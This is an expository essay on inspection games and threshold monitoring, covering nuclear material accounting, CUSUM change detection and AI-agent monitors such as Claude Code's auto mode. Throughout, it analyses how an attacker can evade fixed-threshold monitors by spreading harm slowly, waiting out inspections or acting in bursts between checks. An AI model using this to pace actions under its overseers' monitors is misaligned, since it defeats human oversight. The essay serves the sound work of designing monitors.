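# Threshold monitoring against attackers who choose their own pace: game theory and evidence

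## The inspection game and the choice of pace

Threshold monitoring means watching a noisy measurement of someone's conduct and raising an alarm when it crosses a fixed threshold. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with its physical stock and check whether measurement error can explain the difference. AI developers use one model to check the actions of another. A fixed threshold can work well against accidental faults, but an adversary who knows roughly where it lies can try to avoid an alarm by going slowly, waiting, or acting between checks.

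Game theorists model this contest as an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a situation in which one party, usually with too few resources to check everything, verifies that another party keeps to rules it may have an interest in breaking. It distinguishes these games from ordinary quality control, where nobody acts strategically. The monitor watches and decides when to raise an alarm, and the attacker may break the rules. Much of the literature calls the monitor the "inspector" and the attacker the "inspectee" or "operator".

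### An AI agent under a second model's eye

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets an AI model run commands on the user's computer. By default, it asked the user's permission first, and users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a second model checks each action that could do real damage and either blocks it or lets it run. This became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

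Suppose, as a simplification, that the second model gives every action a score for how dangerous it looks and that any score above a fixed number sets off an alarm. The score is the signal and the fixed number is the alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that set off the alarm. The detection probability is the chance that a harmful action does so, and one minus that chance is the miss rate. (The model in auto mode answers yes or no, without a number, but its designers still had to settle how suspicious an action must look before the answer is yes.)

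Harmless actions sometimes look bad and harmful ones sometimes look fine, so the two sets of scores overlap and no line separates them cleanly. Let harmless actions score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 around both. The choice of threshold then fixes both error rates together:

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
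| 3 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 98% |

Lowering the line from 3 to 1 nearly doubles the detection probability and multiplies the false alarms by more than a hundred.

Anthropic's figures show the same tension. Auto mode starts with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. The filter raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, and missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The slower stage also reasons at length about the case, so these are not two settings of one threshold, and 52 actions is a small sample. At these rates, if ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the filter alone would catch about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms, while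 the full system would catch about eight and raise about 40.

A monitoring system can tolerate more false alarms when each one creates less work. In auto mode, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry, and the system turns to a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI has a model review its internal coding agents and pass suspicious cases to staff. This review produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, out of tens of millions of sessions, as IT Brief Australia reported. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, reviewers would have had to check 40,000 cases for every ten million sessions.

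The monitor's miss rate depends on the actions it is checking. The full auto-mode system missed 17% of the overstepping actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. In a later study that planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions, Anthropic found that the system missed 11%. An attacker can choose its actions with these differences in mind, which an overeager agent does not do. Error rates measured on somebody else's actions are therefore little help in predicting how often the attacker will act or deciding how often the monitor needs to look.

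### The two-by-two game

The simplest version of the problem has one period and two choices for each player. The attacker complies or violates, and the monitor inspects or does not. An inspection (say, a full human review of a session) always finds a violation if there is one. The attacker gains 1 from a missed violation and loses 4 from a caught one. The monitor loses 0.1 for each inspection and 1 for each missed violation. Each cell gives the monitor's payoff first and the attacker's second.

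| | Attacker complies | Attacker violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor inspects** | −0.1, 0 | −0.1, −4 |
| **Monitor does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the monitor always inspects, the attacker complies. If the attacker always complies, inspection wastes 0.1, so the monitor does better to stop. Once it stops, the attacker violates, and the monitor does better to inspect again. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium in this game is one where both players use mixed strategies, which means they choose at random, with a set probability for each action.

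A player will randomize only if both actions have the same expected payoff. If the monitor inspects with probability *p*, the attacker's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4, or 1 − 5*p*, for violating and 0 for complying. The two are equal at *p* = 1/5. If the attacker violates with probability *q*, the monitor loses 0.1 by inspecting, whatever the attacker does, and *q* on average by not inspecting, so it is indifferent at *q* = 1/10. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the general formula for games with this circular pattern of preferences, which yields the same probabilities for these payoffs.

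In equilibrium the attacker's expected payoff is 0, the same as from complying. The monitor expects to lose 0.1. Of this, 0.02 comes from inspections, which take place a fifth of the time at 0.1 each. The other 0.08 comes from uninspected violations, which occur with probability 4/5 × 1/10.

Oddly, each player's probabilities in the solution depend on the other player's payoffs. The inspection rate of 1/5 depends only on the attacker's gain of 1 and penalty of 4, because it must leave the attacker indifferent. The violation rate of 1/10 depends only on the monitor's costs. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the attacker violates as often as before, but the monitor needs to inspect only a tenth of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate without changing the inspection rate. A heavier penalty doesn't reduce violations because the model assumes that the monitor adjusts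 too, a result that many people find hard to accept.

Whether a higher fine reduces violations depends on who receives the money. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket inspection as a game between Munich's transport association and its passengers. The equilibrium share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Here a higher fine does reduce fare dodging, because the association keeps the money and so the fine also enters the monitor's payoffs. In equilibrium, fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason Avenhaus offers is that the checks were not truly random, since habitual dodgers often recognized the inspectors before being checked.

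Real inspections also miss some violations. If we ignore false alarms, the overall chance of catching a violation has to reach 1/5. An inspection that misses 17% of violations must therefore be carried out about 24% of the time to have the same effect on the attacker.

### Announcing the inspection rate

So far neither player can bind itself in advance. In the next version of the game, the monitor announces a policy first and the attacker believes it. Game theorists call this commitment, or inspector leadership.

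If the monitor commits to inspecting 21% of the time, a violation is worth 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 to the attacker, who therefore complies. The monitor's loss falls from 0.1 to 0.021 per period, all of it from inspections. Any rate slightly above 1/5 also deters violations, and the loss approaches 0.02 as the rate approaches 1/5. The monitor inspects hardly more often than in the original equilibrium, but it no longer loses 0.08 per period to undetected violations.

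Without commitment, this outcome is not an equilibrium. A monitor facing an attacker who is sure to comply would rather save the 0.1. The attacker can work that out, so both return to the mixed equilibrium. To keep the commitment, the monitor has to go on inspecting even after a long run of finding nothing, when each inspection looks like waste. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. The result also requires an attacker who believes the announcement and cares about the penalty, and not every attacker will.

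The attacker cannot announce its strategy in the same way. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, based his solution on this asymmetry. The inspected party has already promised to comply, so it can hardly announce that it will break its promise with probability 1/10. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in a broad class of games, the equilibrium payoffs of the player who commits are at least as high as in the game without an announcement.

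The monitor can also commit to a threshold. In another of Avenhaus's models, the monitor checks every time and announces a false-alarm rate, which amounts to announcing a threshold. False alarms harm both sides, as they would if an agency wrongly accused a state of breaking a treaty. The monitor's best policy is therefore the lowest false-alarm rate that still leaves the attacker no better off for violating. With the payoffs above, and ignoring the harm false alarms do to the attacker, that means a detection probability of 1/5. In the earlier example of scores averaging 0 and 3, a threshold of about 3.84 gives that probability and so, in theory, deters the attacker with only one false alarm in roughly 16,000 harmless actions.

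### Where the game came from

The inspection game began in arms control. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, introduced it in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the United States' test-ban and disarmament studies. He gave the inspector a fixed number of inspections to use within a fixed period. The inspector might be checking products of an assembly line, under a treaty limiting arms production, or seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests. Maschler added the announced strategy four years later. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe the same game with a customs inspector and a smuggler in *On the Inspection Game*.

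Avenhaus and Krieger recount that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons changed the emphasis of inspection theory after 1968. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the treaty, had to judge from imperfect measurements whether nuclear material was missing, so the theory had to account for statistical error. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) therefore treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which an opponent chooses what the violation will look like in the data.

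### What the attacker can do with time

In the two-by-two game the attacker decides only whether to violate. Over many periods it also chooses a pace: how much harm to do in each period, when to start and when to pause. This choice lets it get around the deterrent above. With a threshold of 3.84, a single harmful act of size 3 sets off the alarm one time in five, which is enough to make the act unprofitable. If the attacker divides the same harm into three acts of size 1, each raises the average score by only 1. The chance that any of the three sets off the alarm is then below 1%, and violating is worth almost the full gain of 1.

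Slow spreading, which the nuclear literature calls protracted diversion, divides the same total harm over many periods so that each signal stays close to the noise. It exploits a monitor that evaluates each signal separately, without taking earlier ones into account. Von Stengel describes a similar series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the most valuable theft completes the quantity needed for a bomb, although the inspections in that
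 model cannot fail.

Waiting exploits a different weakness, which is that the inspector has a limited number of checks. In Dresher's game the attacker can count the inspector's visits. Von Stengel shows that when the inspector commits to a random schedule, the attacker complies while any inspections remain and then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wanted. The commitment still benefits the inspector, but here it postpones violations and does not always prevent them. An attacker may also wait for reasons outside this model, for instance until it has better access or people have stopped paying attention.

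The remaining form is the burst, in which the attacker does all the harm in one period, most naturally between checks (the nuclear literature calls this abrupt diversion). The attacker relies on finishing before anyone looks, not on appearing innocent. The two AI monitors differ in when they look. Auto mode checks an action before it runs, while OpenAI's system, according to IT Brief UK, reviews an interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. A later review can lead to a penalty or a repair, but it cannot stop something that took seconds. Stopping it requires an earlier check, and a more sensitive threshold would not help.

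Which form suits the attacker depends on how it values harm and time. For inspections spread over a year, Avenhaus and Krieger use a simple payoff, which is the attacker's gain per unit of time multiplied by the time until detection, minus a penalty. With a gain of 1 a month and a penalty of 4, a violation is worthwhile only if the attacker expects it to last more than four months. The formula holds the gain per month fixed, but an attacker who chooses its pace changes both the gain and the time until detection, since doing less harm per period usually delays the alarm. The choice of pace therefore depends on the product of the two, which is the damage done before detection.

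In this example, the threshold is 2 and the attacker keeps a steady pace until the first alarm. The damage includes harm done in the period of the alarm. At 3 units of harm per period, the alarm comes after 1.2 periods on average and the damage is about 3.6 units. At 1 unit per period, it comes after 6.3 periods and the damage is 6.3 units. The slower attack does more harm because cutting the pace to a third makes the delay more than five times as long. Slowing down much further reduces the damage. At 0.1 units per period, the average damage is about 3.5 units, because the alarm occasionally goes off even without an attack, and over about 35 periods one of these false alarms is likely to end the attack.

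Deadlines also limit how slowly an attacker can go. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish two aims for a monitor. In "playing for time", the monitor does worse with every week that detection is delayed. In "critical time", it wins if the alarm comes before a deadline and loses otherwise. The IAEA has set such time limits according to how long it takes to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. They range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

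An attacker can have its own deadline. If it needs to do 6 units of harm within three periods, it has to average 2 per period. At a steady 2 per period, with the threshold also at 2, it has a 12.5% chance of finishing without an alarm. With twelve periods, it can do half a unit per period, and the chance rises to 44%.

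## Spreading a fixed total over many periods

The obvious defence against an attacker who divides its harm into small pieces is to add up the signals. Game theorists studied this defence for nuclear plants, where someone might remove plutonium a little at a time while every measurement of the stock is slightly wrong. They worked out how effective it is and what the monitor gives up by relying on it.

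### Missing material and measurement error

Nuclear material accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts a period with a measured stock of 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. Its book inventory, the amount that should be there at the end, is 105 kg. If staff then measure 104.6 kg, the 0.4 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for". With perfect measurements and no losses, this difference would always be zero. Real measurements leave some difference in every period, and it is often negative, as if the plant had gained material.

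The monitor has to decide how large a difference is too large. *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting* (Siri, Ruderman and Dresher, 1978), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the practice of the time. The regulator set a limit of two standard deviations of measurement error, and a plant whose difference exceeded twice that limit had to shut down for a special inventory. A lower threshold would have meant more shutdowns, and Siri, Ruderman and Dresher warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop taking alarms seriously.

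The model plant is a small plutonium facility that takes stock every two months with an error of 0.3 kg, which puts the shutdown threshold at 1.2 kg. In the model, 3 kg is enough to make a credible threat. A thief who took 3 kg at once would almost certainly cause a shutdown. One who took 0.5 kg in each of six periods would face only about a 6% risk of shutdown over the year, if the errors of different periods are independent.

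This kind of accounting is unusually well suited to theoretical analysis. The attacker needs a definite quantity, the plant balances its accounts at regular intervals, and the size of the measurement errors is known from long experience. States without nuclear weapons also wanted an official finding at fixed dates, such as the end of each year, so theorists could study a game with a known number of periods.

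With one period, ordinary statistics is enough, because the monitor only has to choose between "nothing is missing" and "the full amount is missing". Over many periods, a thief can divide the same total in endless ways, and each leaves a different pattern in the data. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, compared tests against the two extremes, theft in a single burst and theft spread slowly over time, reasoning that the inspector never knows which to expect.

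### The solution when only the total matters

In the basic game, the attacker needs a fixed total, scaled to 1. Taking less is worthless to it, and taking more brings no extra gain. Before the first period, the attacker decides whether to take anything and, if so, how much to take in each of the *n* periods. The monitor sees a signal for each period, equal to the amount taken plus a normally distributed error. It decides only once, after the last period, whether to raise the alarm. It may use any test whose false-alarm probability over all *n* periods together is at most a set value α.

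Once the attacker has decided to steal, the two sides want exactly opposite things, since one wants the detection probability to be high and the other wants it low. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the solution of this contest, which Avenhaus had found earlier. If both play as well as they can,

detection probability = Φ( 1/√(**1**′Σ**1**) − U(1−α) ).

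The symbols have the following meanings:

- Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*.
- U is the inverse of Φ. U(1−α) is the height of the alarm threshold in standard deviations, which is 1.645 when α is 5%.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of the signals. Its diagonal holds the variance of each period's error, and the other entries describe how the errors of two periods move together.
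- **1** is a column of *n* ones and **1**′ is the same thing written as a row. Multiplying them with Σ adds up all its entries, so **1**′Σ**1** is the variance of the sum of the signals.

The fraction 1/√(**1**′Σ**1**) is therefore the stolen total measured in standard deviations of the summed error. If the attacker needs an amount *M*, the fraction becomes *M*/√(**1**′Σ**1**).

The monitor's best test is the sum test, which adds the signals from all periods and raises the alarm if their sum exceeds √(**1**′Σ**1**) × U(1−α). The attacker's best plan is to divide its total in the proportions Σ**1**/(**1**′Σ**1**), so that each period's share is proportional to the covariance between that period's error and the error of the sum. With independent errors, the share is proportional to the period's variance. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 in one period and 2 in another, the attacker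 takes a fifth of the total in the first and four fifths in the second, noisier period. If all periods are equally noisy, it takes the same amount in each.

One half of the proof shows that the monitor can guarantee the detection probability in the formula. The sum of the signals has the same average however the attacker divides its total, so the sum test catches every plan equally often.

For the other half, suppose the monitor knew the attacker's plan. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the best test in that case. With independent errors, this test weights each signal by the amount taken in that period divided by the variance of the signal's error. If the attacker takes amounts proportional to the variances, the weights are all equal, so even a monitor who knew the plan could do no better than the sum test, which adds up the signals. The same argument works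 for correlated errors.

As in the two-by-two game, the attacker randomizes over whether to steal, but once it decides to steal, neither its plan nor the monitor's test needs to be random. The attacker's best plan doesn't depend on the threshold, so learning the threshold wouldn't change the plan. The sum test is the same whatever the attacker's plan or total. Stealing a burst in a randomly chosen period would only hurt the attacker, because the monitor could switch to a test that looks for one large signal.

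### Why intermediate checks add nothing

When the monitor adds the signals of successive periods, the stock measured between two periods cancels out, because it is subtracted as the closing stock of one and added as the opening stock of the next. The total is the initial stock, plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out, minus the final stock. A monitor that cares only about catching the theft by the end of the year could therefore skip every inventory in between without reducing its chance of doing so.

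Adding the quarters together cancels errors in measuring the stock between them. If the staff measure the stock at the end of March as too low, the first quarter appears to be missing material and the second appears to have gained the same amount, which gives the monitor no information about theft. Avenhaus also proved that combining the signals in other ways doesn't help if the new combinations preserve all the information in them.

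The result depends on the attacker using its best plan. If the monitor knew in advance that the attacker would use a worse one, the intermediate figures would be useful. They would also help to show when the material went missing, and they are essential if the monitor wants to detect a loss before the year ends. Here the theory differs from the official aims of safeguards, since the IAEA wants detection to be both likely and early. Avenhaus quotes a 1981 statement on IAEA practice that timeliness was never as important as detection sensitivity, but the difference in importance was not quantified.

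### An example with twelve periods

In one example, an attacker needs a total of 6 units over twelve periods. The errors in each period are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm across all twelve periods.

The monitor can compare each period's signal with its own threshold. Keeping the overall false-alarm probability at 5% then limits each period's probability to about 0.43%, which requires a threshold of 2.63. Alternatively, the monitor can use the sum test. The sum of twelve independent errors has a standard deviation of √12, or 3.46, so the threshold for the sum is 1.645 × 3.46, or 5.70. The detection probabilities are as follows.

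| How the attacker divides 6 units | Separate thresholds | Sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in one period | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 3 in each of two periods | 88% | 53% |
| 2 in each of three periods | 62% | 53% |
| 1 in each of six periods | 29% | 53% |
| 0.5 in each of twelve periods | 18% | 53% |

Separate thresholds catch a burst almost every time, but an attacker who knows about them will spread the total evenly, which is the best reply to both equal thresholds and the sum test. Equal thresholds catch an even spread 18% of the time, and the sum test catches it nearly three times as often.

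A detection probability of 53% is still low, but no test using the same data with a 5% false-alarm probability does better against even spreading, because the 6 units amount to only 1.73 standard deviations of the summed error. Only more accurate measurements or a greater tolerance for false alarms would help. Accepting false alarms 10% of the time, for example, would raise the detection probability to about 67%.

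The sum test lowers the chance of catching a burst from near certainty to 53%, as the first row shows. If that is unacceptable, the monitor can run both tests and give each half of the 5% false-alarm allowance. It then catches a burst more than 99.9% of the time and an evenly spread total at least 41% of the time. Avenhaus reports that experts rejected such "batteries of tests" as impractical because nobody could keep the overall false-alarm probability under control. Splitting the allowance does keep that probability at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, but with many tests each would get a very small share. In this example, running both tests seems reasonable, since near certainty of catching the hasty attacker is worth a loss of 12 percentage points against the patient one.

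Adding up the periods helps more when the total stolen is larger relative to the noise. At the model plutonium plant, six separate thresholds of 1.2 kg would catch the patient thief's theft of 3 kg 6% of the time. A test on the sum, with the same yearly false-alarm probability, would catch it about 70% of the time.

### How the total grows with time

Adding up the signals doesn't stop a patient attacker from taking more over a longer time. Let *p* be the detection probability that the attacker is willing to accept and σ the standard deviation of each period's error. If the errors are independent, turning the formula around gives the largest total it can take:

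*M* = σ√*n* × ( U(1−α) + U(*p*) ).

The total an attacker can take at a given risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of periods. Against a monitor with a 5% false-alarm probability, an attacker who accepts a 50% risk can take 1.6 units in one period, 5.7 units over twelve and 11.4 units over forty-eight. Going from twelve periods to forty-eight doubles the total in four times the time, so the attacker has to halve its pace, from about 0.47 units per period to 0.24.

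The square root appears because the stolen amounts add up while the errors partly cancel. The combined error over *n* periods grows only as √*n*, and a theft can stay hidden in it only if the total stolen grows no faster. An attacker can take much more when each period has a separate threshold. With the same two probabilities, the attacker can then take 12.5 units over twelve periods and about 42 over forty-eight. The total grows almost in proportion to time because the attacker can try to stay just below the threshold in every period.

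The rule holds only if the errors are independent. If a scale always reads slightly wrong in the same direction, the summed error grows as fast as *n*. The rule also applies only when the total time span gets longer, not when the same span is divided more finely. If the plant takes stock monthly instead of yearly, the summed error for the year stays the same, and so does the amount the attacker can take.

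More frequent stocktaking can even make a monitor that judges each period separately less effective. In a numerical example from Avenhaus, the detection probability fell as the number of inventories per year rose, because each check had to use a stricter threshold. In the cases where the monitor did detect the theft, the expected time to detection did not keep falling as inventories were added. A monitor of this kind therefore has some best number of checks.

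### The objection that nobody knows the payoffs

Critics of the game-theoretic approach objected that it requires numbers nobody has, such as how bad an undetected theft of plutonium is for the inspector and how much it is worth to avoid a false accusation. A review group whose report was published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1979 viewed such methods favorably overall but had reservations about their immediate practical use.

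The group had mainly looked at the model by Siri and colleagues, against which the objection is strong. In that model the monitor's loss combines the cost of inventories and searches, the value of stolen and recovered material, and a penalty for misjudging how much was taken. Siri and colleagues themselves call accurate estimates of all these values "difficult, if not impossible". The best fixed threshold for their model plant was 1.91 standard deviations. Changing most of the inputs had little effect on the threshold, but it rose almost in step with the amount they treated as a credible threat, and it was also sensitive to the penalty for misjudgement.

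Avenhaus replied that the game can be solved in two steps. The first step holds the false-alarm probability fixed and derives the sum test and the attacker's plan, assuming only that the monitor wants to catch a theft and the attacker wants to avoid being caught. Only the second step requires payoffs, which determine how many false alarms to accept and how often the attacker steals. He also criticized the American model for treating the two sides as pure opponents, since a false alarm harms them both.

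This partly answers the critics. An inspectorate can choose a false-alarm probability on practical grounds, as it would a budget, and then use the best test for that probability. The form of the test no longer depends on a judgement about costs, but choosing the probability still requires that judgement, which the critics said nobody could make precisely.

In the American study, the monitor did better with a secret threshold drawn at random, from slightly below zero to 4 standard deviations, than with the best fixed threshold. This seems to contradict the result above. The random threshold cut the monitor's expected loss by about half, from 24.8 to 12.2 in the study's units, and reduced the average amount stolen from 539 grams to 131.

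The results differ because the attacker can choose how much to take in only one of the games. In the study by Siri and colleagues, there is one period and the attacker decides the amount. When it knows the threshold is 1.91, it is most likely to take about 1.1 standard deviations' worth, which usually goes unnoticed. If the threshold is secret, the attacker can't use it to choose the amount. In the game with a fixed total, the attacker can't adjust the amount to the threshold even when it knows it, so secrecy doesn't help the monitor. A monitor that doesn't know how much the attacker wants may therefore have reason to keep its threshold secret, even if it also adds up its signals.

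Avenhaus acknowledged in the same work that the two-step reply has a limit. When the timing of the alarm matters, the first step is no longer independent of the payoffs. Someone has to specify how much better it is to catch a theft in March than in June, and that number can't be derived from statistics.

### Early detection and the option to retreat

Avenhaus and Zamir analyzed this harder problem for two periods. The attacker again needs a total of 1 and first takes some amount *m* between 0 and 1. Both sides then see the first signal. The monitor either raises the alarm, which ends the game, or lets it continue. If it continues, the attacker can take the remaining 1 − *m* or retreat and take nothing more. The monitor makes its final decision after the second signal. It suffers an extra loss for material taken in the first period if it doesn't raise the alarm at once.

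In principle both sides could respond to the signals in very complicated ways. The first results rule most of these out, because they show that in any equilibrium both players use thresholds:

- After the first period, the monitor raises the alarm if the signal exceeds a fixed value.
- After the second period, it does so if the second signal exceeds a value that depends on the first. The higher the first signal was, the lower this second threshold is.
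- The attacker retreats if the first signal was too high for comfort. The more it has already taken, the higher the signal it will tolerate before giving up.

If early detection has no value and the attacker cannot retreat, the solution is again the sum test. The monitor could raise the alarm after the first period but never does. After the second period, it raises the alarm if the sum of the two signals exceeds a constant. The sum test therefore does not depend on forcing the monitor to wait, since the monitor gains nothing from raising the alarm early.

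When early detection does have value, the monitor also uses its first threshold. The equations for this case are too complicated to solve by hand. Avenhaus and Zamir proved that the attacker must randomize how much it takes in the first period. They conjecture that it either complies throughout, with some probability, or takes one fixed amount *m* and then completes the theft unless the alarm stops it. Their numerical results describe this conjectured equilibrium. They also expect, without proof, that thresholds remain the right strategies for more than two periods.

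Surprisingly, the attacker never retreats in this equilibrium, although it could. Suppose the first signal were high enough to make the attacker give up for certain. The monitor could work this out and would know that it would learn nothing more from the second period. If it was ever going to raise the alarm after such a signal, it would do so immediately, because waiting would leave it worse off. Any signal high enough to make the attacker retreat would therefore trigger the alarm before the attacker could act.

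When the monitor puts more value on early detection, the attacker steals later but succeeds almost as often. In the numerical solutions, the monitor loses 0.8 from any alarm and 1 from an undetected theft, and the attacker gains 1 from success and loses 2 if there is an alarm. When the monitor's penalty for delay is small (0.05 per unit taken early), the attacker takes half of its total in the first period, and the first threshold is so high, at 3.28, that it rarely matters. When the penalty is 0.6, the threshold drops to 1.72 and the attacker takes only 32% in the first period. The probability that a theft occurs and succeeds falls only from 37% to 35%.

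### What a heavier penalty does

The same calculations, with a delay cost of 0.05 and a cost to the monitor of 0.8 per alarm, give these results as the attacker's penalty for an alarm rises.

| Penalty | Probability of diversion | False-alarm probability | Miss rate | Probability of undetected diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
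| 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2.8 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 4.0 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 6.0 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

A heavier penalty makes theft rarer. But as the penalty rises, the probability that a theft occurs and goes undetected triples before slowly falling. At a penalty of 6, it is still almost three times as high as at a penalty of 0.4.

The reason is that the monitor relaxes. In equilibrium the attacker must be indifferent between stealing and complying. In this model it also suffers the penalty when the alarm is false, so complying costs it the penalty times the false-alarm probability. If *b* is the penalty, the two options are equally good when

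miss rate = *b*/(1 + *b*) × (1 − false-alarm probability).

With a penalty of 0.4, the fraction *b*/(1 + *b*) is only 0.29, so the monitor has to catch most thefts to keep stealing from being worthwhile. This requires a threshold so low that half of all honest operators set it off. With a penalty of 6, the fraction is 0.86. The monitor can then miss most thefts and still leave the attacker no better off for stealing, which lets it avoid false alarms.

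Theft becomes rarer for a related reason. At the strict threshold that goes with a penalty of 0.4, one more percentage point of false alarms would reduce the miss rate by only about half a point. At the relaxed threshold that goes with a penalty of 6, it would reduce the miss rate by almost six points. The monitor would therefore gain by lowering its threshold again unless there were few thefts to catch, so the probability of theft has to fall until that gain disappears.

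Undetected theft is the theft rate multiplied by the miss rate. Up to a penalty of about 2.8, undetected theft increases because the miss rate rises faster than theft declines. Beyond that point it falls, because theft keeps declining while the miss rate is already high and has little room to rise. In the two-by-two game, raising the penalty from 4 to 9 likewise increases uninspected violations, from 8% to 9% of periods. In the accounting game, the violation rate also responds to the penalty, because the rate at which false alarms trade off against misses changes as the penalty rises.

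Even so, the monitor's expected loss falls from 0.78 to 0.42 as the penalty rises from 0.4 to 6, because it has far fewer alarms, each of which adds 0.8 to its loss. This may not be good news for a society worried about stolen plutonium. The result reflects a monitor for which an alarm is almost as bad as an undetected theft, and whose measurements are poor. The tabulated error rates correspond to a measurement error in each period as large as the entire amount the attacker needs. A monitor with better instruments would let much less through.

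The cost of an alarm to the monitor matters more than the penalty. Avenhaus and Zamir held the penalty at 1.2 and varied this cost from 0.1 to 0.9. The false-alarm probability stayed at about 15% or 16% and the miss rate at about 46%, but the probability of diversion rose from 6% to 84%, and undetected diversion rose from 3% to 39%. When alarms cost more, the monitor is more reluctant to raise them, so the attacker diverts more often, up to the point where the monitor has reason to act. Making alarms cheaper to investigate therefore reduces undetected diversion throughout the range they studied, which a heavier penalty does not.

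All these figures are for a monitor that cannot commit to its thresholds. One that can commit to slightly stricter thresholds deters theft here too, and its only loss comes from false alarms. That loss falls from about 0.40 at a penalty of 0.4 to about 0.013 at a penalty of 6, because a heavier penalty lets the monitor deter theft with hardly any false alarms.

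## How slowly to go when monitoring has no end date

The sum test needs an end date, but a power grid or a fleet of AI agents runs indefinitely, and its operators want to know about an attack soon after it begins. Statisticians call this problem change detection. The signals follow one distribution during normal operation and shift to another at an unknown time, and the monitor has to detect the shift quickly.

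A monitor with no end date will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, because noise produces every pattern sooner or later. The useful measure is therefore how often false alarms happen, and the monitor limits this by keeping the mean time between them at or above a chosen number of periods, γ. With one check a minute, γ = 10,000 allows about one false alarm a week. Within this limit, the aim is to keep the detection delay (the time from the start of a violation to the alarm) short.

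### How CUSUM works

The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a shift. In the notation of Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, the score after period *t* is

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),

and the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*. The term ℓₜ is the natural logarithm of a ratio. The ratio compares how probable the latest signal would be during an attack with how probable it would be in normal operation. A signal that fits an attack better raises the score, and one that fits normal operation better lowers it.

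If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and an attack shifts the mean from 0 to μ, ℓ equals μ times the signal, minus μ²/2. For μ = 1, each signal therefore adds its value minus 1/2. In this example, the attack starts in period 5.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Change before the floor at zero | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
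| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

With *h* = 3, the alarm comes in period 8, although no single signal exceeds 2.1.

The floor at zero stops an attacker from benefiting from a long clean record. Each harmless period lowers the score by 0.5 on average. Without the floor, the score would be about −500 after 1,000 harmless periods, and an attack of size 1 would take another 1,000 periods just to bring it back to zero.

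Raising the threshold reduces false alarms much faster than it delays detection. The chance that noise alone lifts the score to *h* falls roughly as e^(−*h*), so *h* only has to grow like the logarithm of γ. During an attack the score rises by μ²/2 per period on average. The delay for a shift of fixed size is therefore approximately

2 log γ / μ²

when γ is large, a result that Gary Lorden proved in 1971. For a shift of 1, the average delay is about 6 periods at γ = 100, 15 at γ = 10,000 and 24 at γ = 1,000,000. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer costs the monitor only nine periods of delay.

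### An attacker who knows γ

Lorden's result holds the size of the shift fixed while γ grows, but an attacker who knows γ has no reason to keep it fixed. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025), the attacker chooses μ after learning γ and keeps it constant until the alarm.

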